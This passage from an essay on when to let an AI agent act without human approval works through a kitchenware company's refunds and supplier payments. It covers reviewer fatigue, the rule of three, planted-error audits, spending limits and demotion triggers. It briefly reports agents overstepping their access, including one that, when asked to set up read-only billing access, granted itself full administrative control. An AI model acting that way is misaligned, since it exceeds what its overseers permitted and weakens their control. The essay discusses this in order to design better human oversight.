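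An agent can meet both conditions on corrections simply because its reviewer is getting tired. Suppose an agent gets 20 payments in every 1,000 wrong and never improves. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did for Anthropic's testers during a session, the reviewer would correct three or four of those errors at first and one later, so the agent would appear to be learning. Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors periodically. Read literally, their rule also could never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate can't fall.

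### The rule of three

A company can avoid relying on a trend by asking how high the agent's error rate could plausibly be. Suppose the agent has made *n* independent payments and none was harmful. If its true rate of harmful payments is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

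*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact formula for medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is roughly 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication to remember this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The rule works well for more than about 30 cases.

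By this rule, 300 clean payments put the upper bound at 1%. The kitchenware company makes about 20 supplier payments a week, so it would need 15 weeks to collect them.

The company has to fix the number of payments in advance and count every failure. One bad payment in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the company restarts the count after each failure and promotes the agent at its first clean run, a poor agent will eventually pass. An agent that gets 1% of payments wrong has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, but about a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten separate attempts.

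### When the record consists of approvals

The rule requires 300 harmless payments, but the company usually knows only that the bookkeeper approved 300 payments. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical trials, recommends that anyone who reads "no harm detected" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

Let *s* be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, which is one minus the miss rate. A harmful payment then turns up in the record with probability *ps*, not *p*. A record with no catches therefore bounds *ps* at 3/*n*, and the agent's own rate at:

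*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

If the bookkeeper catches 13.6% of bad payments, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, 300 clean approvals give 3/(300 × 0.136), or about 7%. The bound changes quickly with the quality of the review:

| Share of harmful actions caught | Upper bound after 300 clean approvals | Clean approvals needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 600 |
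| 13.6% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 20% | 6,000 |

With the 13.6% reviewer, the kitchenware company would need more than two years of payments to reach 1%.

Approval logs can contain many harmful actions. Yan's rule-writers approved 133 overreach actions, and a system that treated approvals as proof of good behaviour would have learned from them.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every kind of harmful payment. If the prompt never shows the account number, she catches none of the payments that go to a wrong account, and no number of approvals can establish an upper limit on how many of those there are.

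A clean approval record still puts a probable limit on the loss that the bookkeeper's review prevents. That loss is *psL* per payment, where *L* is the loss from a bad payment. The record bounds *ps* at 3/*n* however good or bad she is at reviewing, so her review is probably preventing less than 3*L*/*n* per payment. For refunds of up to 50 euros, the limit after 300 clean approvals is 50 cents per refund, which is what a minute of her time costs. By the review inequality from earlier, the company could reasonably stop that review. But the agent might still be getting 7% of refunds wrong, so the company may need to replace the review with a better check.

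### Measuring what the reviewer catches

Planting errors is the direct way to estimate *s*. If the bookkeeper catches 18 of 20 planted errors, she probably catches at least 72% of errors overall. Using that cautious figure, 300 approvals with no errors found put an upper bound of about 1.4% on the agent's error rate.

Later audits can raise *s*, because a harmful payment counts as caught if it is discovered before the company judges the record. Suppose the bookkeeper catches only 13.6% of bad payments at the prompt, but a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements reveals 90% of the rest. Together they catch 91%, and the bound after 300 clean payments falls to 1.1%. The company should then count only payments that the comparison has already covered.

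It could also audit past payments. Calling the supplier about each of 300 old payments would take 25 hours at five minutes a call, but it would give much stronger evidence than another two years of quick approvals. Someone other than the bookkeeper should make the calls, since she may overlook the same things again.

### Objections to a clean record

**A model update can make the record obsolete.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* ties the evidence to one deployment, including its model version, harness, tools and access rights. The evidence normally becomes invalid if the model or harness changes in a way that could alter tested behaviour. If the software company replaced the model every 12 weeks, the kitchenware company would never complete a 15-week record.

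The company can test the new model on saved cases, as it would a fallback agent, instead of waiting for 300 new invoices. It should keep using the old model until the new one passes, if the supplier allows that. For less important changes, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes retesting only the affected parts.

**Small samples usually miss rare disasters.** If an agent gets one payment in 1,000 badly wrong, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 payments will contain no such error. If each error lost 50,000 euros, the agent would lose an average of 50 euros per payment, even though the sample showed no errors.

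**Conditions change after the move.** The customers who requested the first 300 refunds knew that someone read their requests. Once people learn that refunds under 50 euros are granted without questions, a different kind of customer may start requesting them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends repeated testing because an agent's reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions drift away from those of the original test.

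**Repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue.** Salerno and colleagues warn that it doesn't necessarily show what the user wants. A system that promoted actions automatically after enough approvals would give the agent the most freedom where its user was paying the least attention. The owner, not the person tired of answering prompts, should decide whether to promote an action, after seeing the results of the planted errors.

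Limits on amount and scope are the best reply to most of these objections, because they still hold if the record was misleading. If refunds are capped at 50 euros each and 1,500 euros a week, losses can't exceed 1,500 euros in any week, whatever the true error rate. Developers seem to agree, since Wu and colleagues found that they want bounded agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81% said a clearly bounded scope made them more likely to grant a permission, while 57% said the same of trust in the tool or its maker based on experience or reputation.

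The move should also leave the agent's access unchanged. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control. An agent that no longer needs approval for small refunds needs a tool that can only make small refunds.

### Moving back to approval

Weber and Taneja would have a person authorise every promotion but let the system demote a skill automatically. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, also uses automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade worsens the agent's test results. Treating promotion and demotion differently is reasonable, because a week of undeserved autonomy could do much more harm than a week of needless approvals, which wastes a little time.

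For small refunds, the kitchenware company might return to approval when any of these happens:

- someone finds one serious error, such as a refund to a person who never bought anything
- three of the last 100 refunds turn out to be wrong
- the model, the tools or the agent's access changes, or a limit stops working
- the number of refunds goes well beyond anything in the record
- six months pass without a fresh test

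The last of these follows a suggestion in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that permission could lapse after a set time unless someone renews it. Claude Code already returns temporarily to requiring approval after repeated blocks.

A rule that demotes the agent for ordinary errors needs to tolerate a few of them. If 1% of refunds are wrong, 63% of batches of 100 will contain at least one error, so demoting the agent after a single mistake would switch it back and forth between roles. A threshold of three errors would be reached in only 8% of batches, but in 88% if the error rate rose to 5%. The count includes only errors that someone finds, so the audits have to continue after the promotion.

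Demotion also creates work for people, who must be able to do it. A model update could return every type of action to approval at once, which for the wholesaler would mean 50 hours of unplanned reviews a week. It would be better to change the model for one type of action at a time, and to agree in advance which payments can wait.

The reviewers need practice too, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. If the bookkeeper handles a few randomly chosen refunds herself each week, the company can also compare her decisions with the agent's.

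Even then, approval may not be safer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that an agent whose actions nobody approves at the time, but which has a well-tested way to stop safely, may be less risky than one that depends on an unreliable person. The company should therefore add the bookkeeper's approval and keep the automated check on.

### A full assignment for the kitchenware company

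Suppose the company handles 30 small refunds, 3 large refunds and 20 supplier payments a week, and takes on a new supplier about once a month. Its assignment might look like this:

| Action | Agent's role | Limits and the person's part | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds up to 50 euros | Default | Ten an hour, 1,500 euros a week and one per customer a month; a weekly comparison with the warehouse's log of returned parcels | Each loss is small, and 300 cases take only ten weeks |
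| Refunds above 50 euros | Co-pilot | The bookkeeper enters her own figure before she sees the agent's | Mistakes cost more, and 300 cases would take about two years |
| New suppliers and changed bank details | Co-pilot | She calls the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice | A payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and the agent's files can't settle who the supplier is |
| Invoices from known suppliers | Co-pilot | She approves each payment, with the order and the previous account number on screen | The amounts are large compared with the cost of a review |
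| After-hours requests | Fallback | The agent confirms receipt, takes down at most two mispriced pages and sends no money | Nobody is there to approve or stop a payment, and most requests can wait until morning |

Small refunds should also wait until morning. The delay does little harm to the customer, and at night nobody would notice a run of wrong refunds. If a customer asks for a second refund within a month, the request goes to the bookkeeper as an exception.

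The agent's role for new suppliers is unlikely to change. At one new supplier a month, 300 cases would take 25 years to collect, and a clean record with old suppliers is poor evidence of how the agent would handle new ones. Better verification by the bank could justify a change sooner than the agent's record could.

Invoices from known suppliers are the hardest to assign to a role, because the agent may handle them very well. The earlier bound on what a review prevents, 3*L*/*n*, gives a cautious test. The company can drop the review once this bound falls below the review's cost, which happens when *n* exceeds 3*L* divided by that cost. A three-minute review costs 1.50 euros, so if a bad payment loses the whole amount, the company would need 1,000 clean payments, or at least a year's worth, to drop the review for invoices of up to 500 euros. For the 4,200-euro invoice it would need 8,400,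 which is more than eight years of payments without a change of model, so the bookkeeper should expect to keep approving it.
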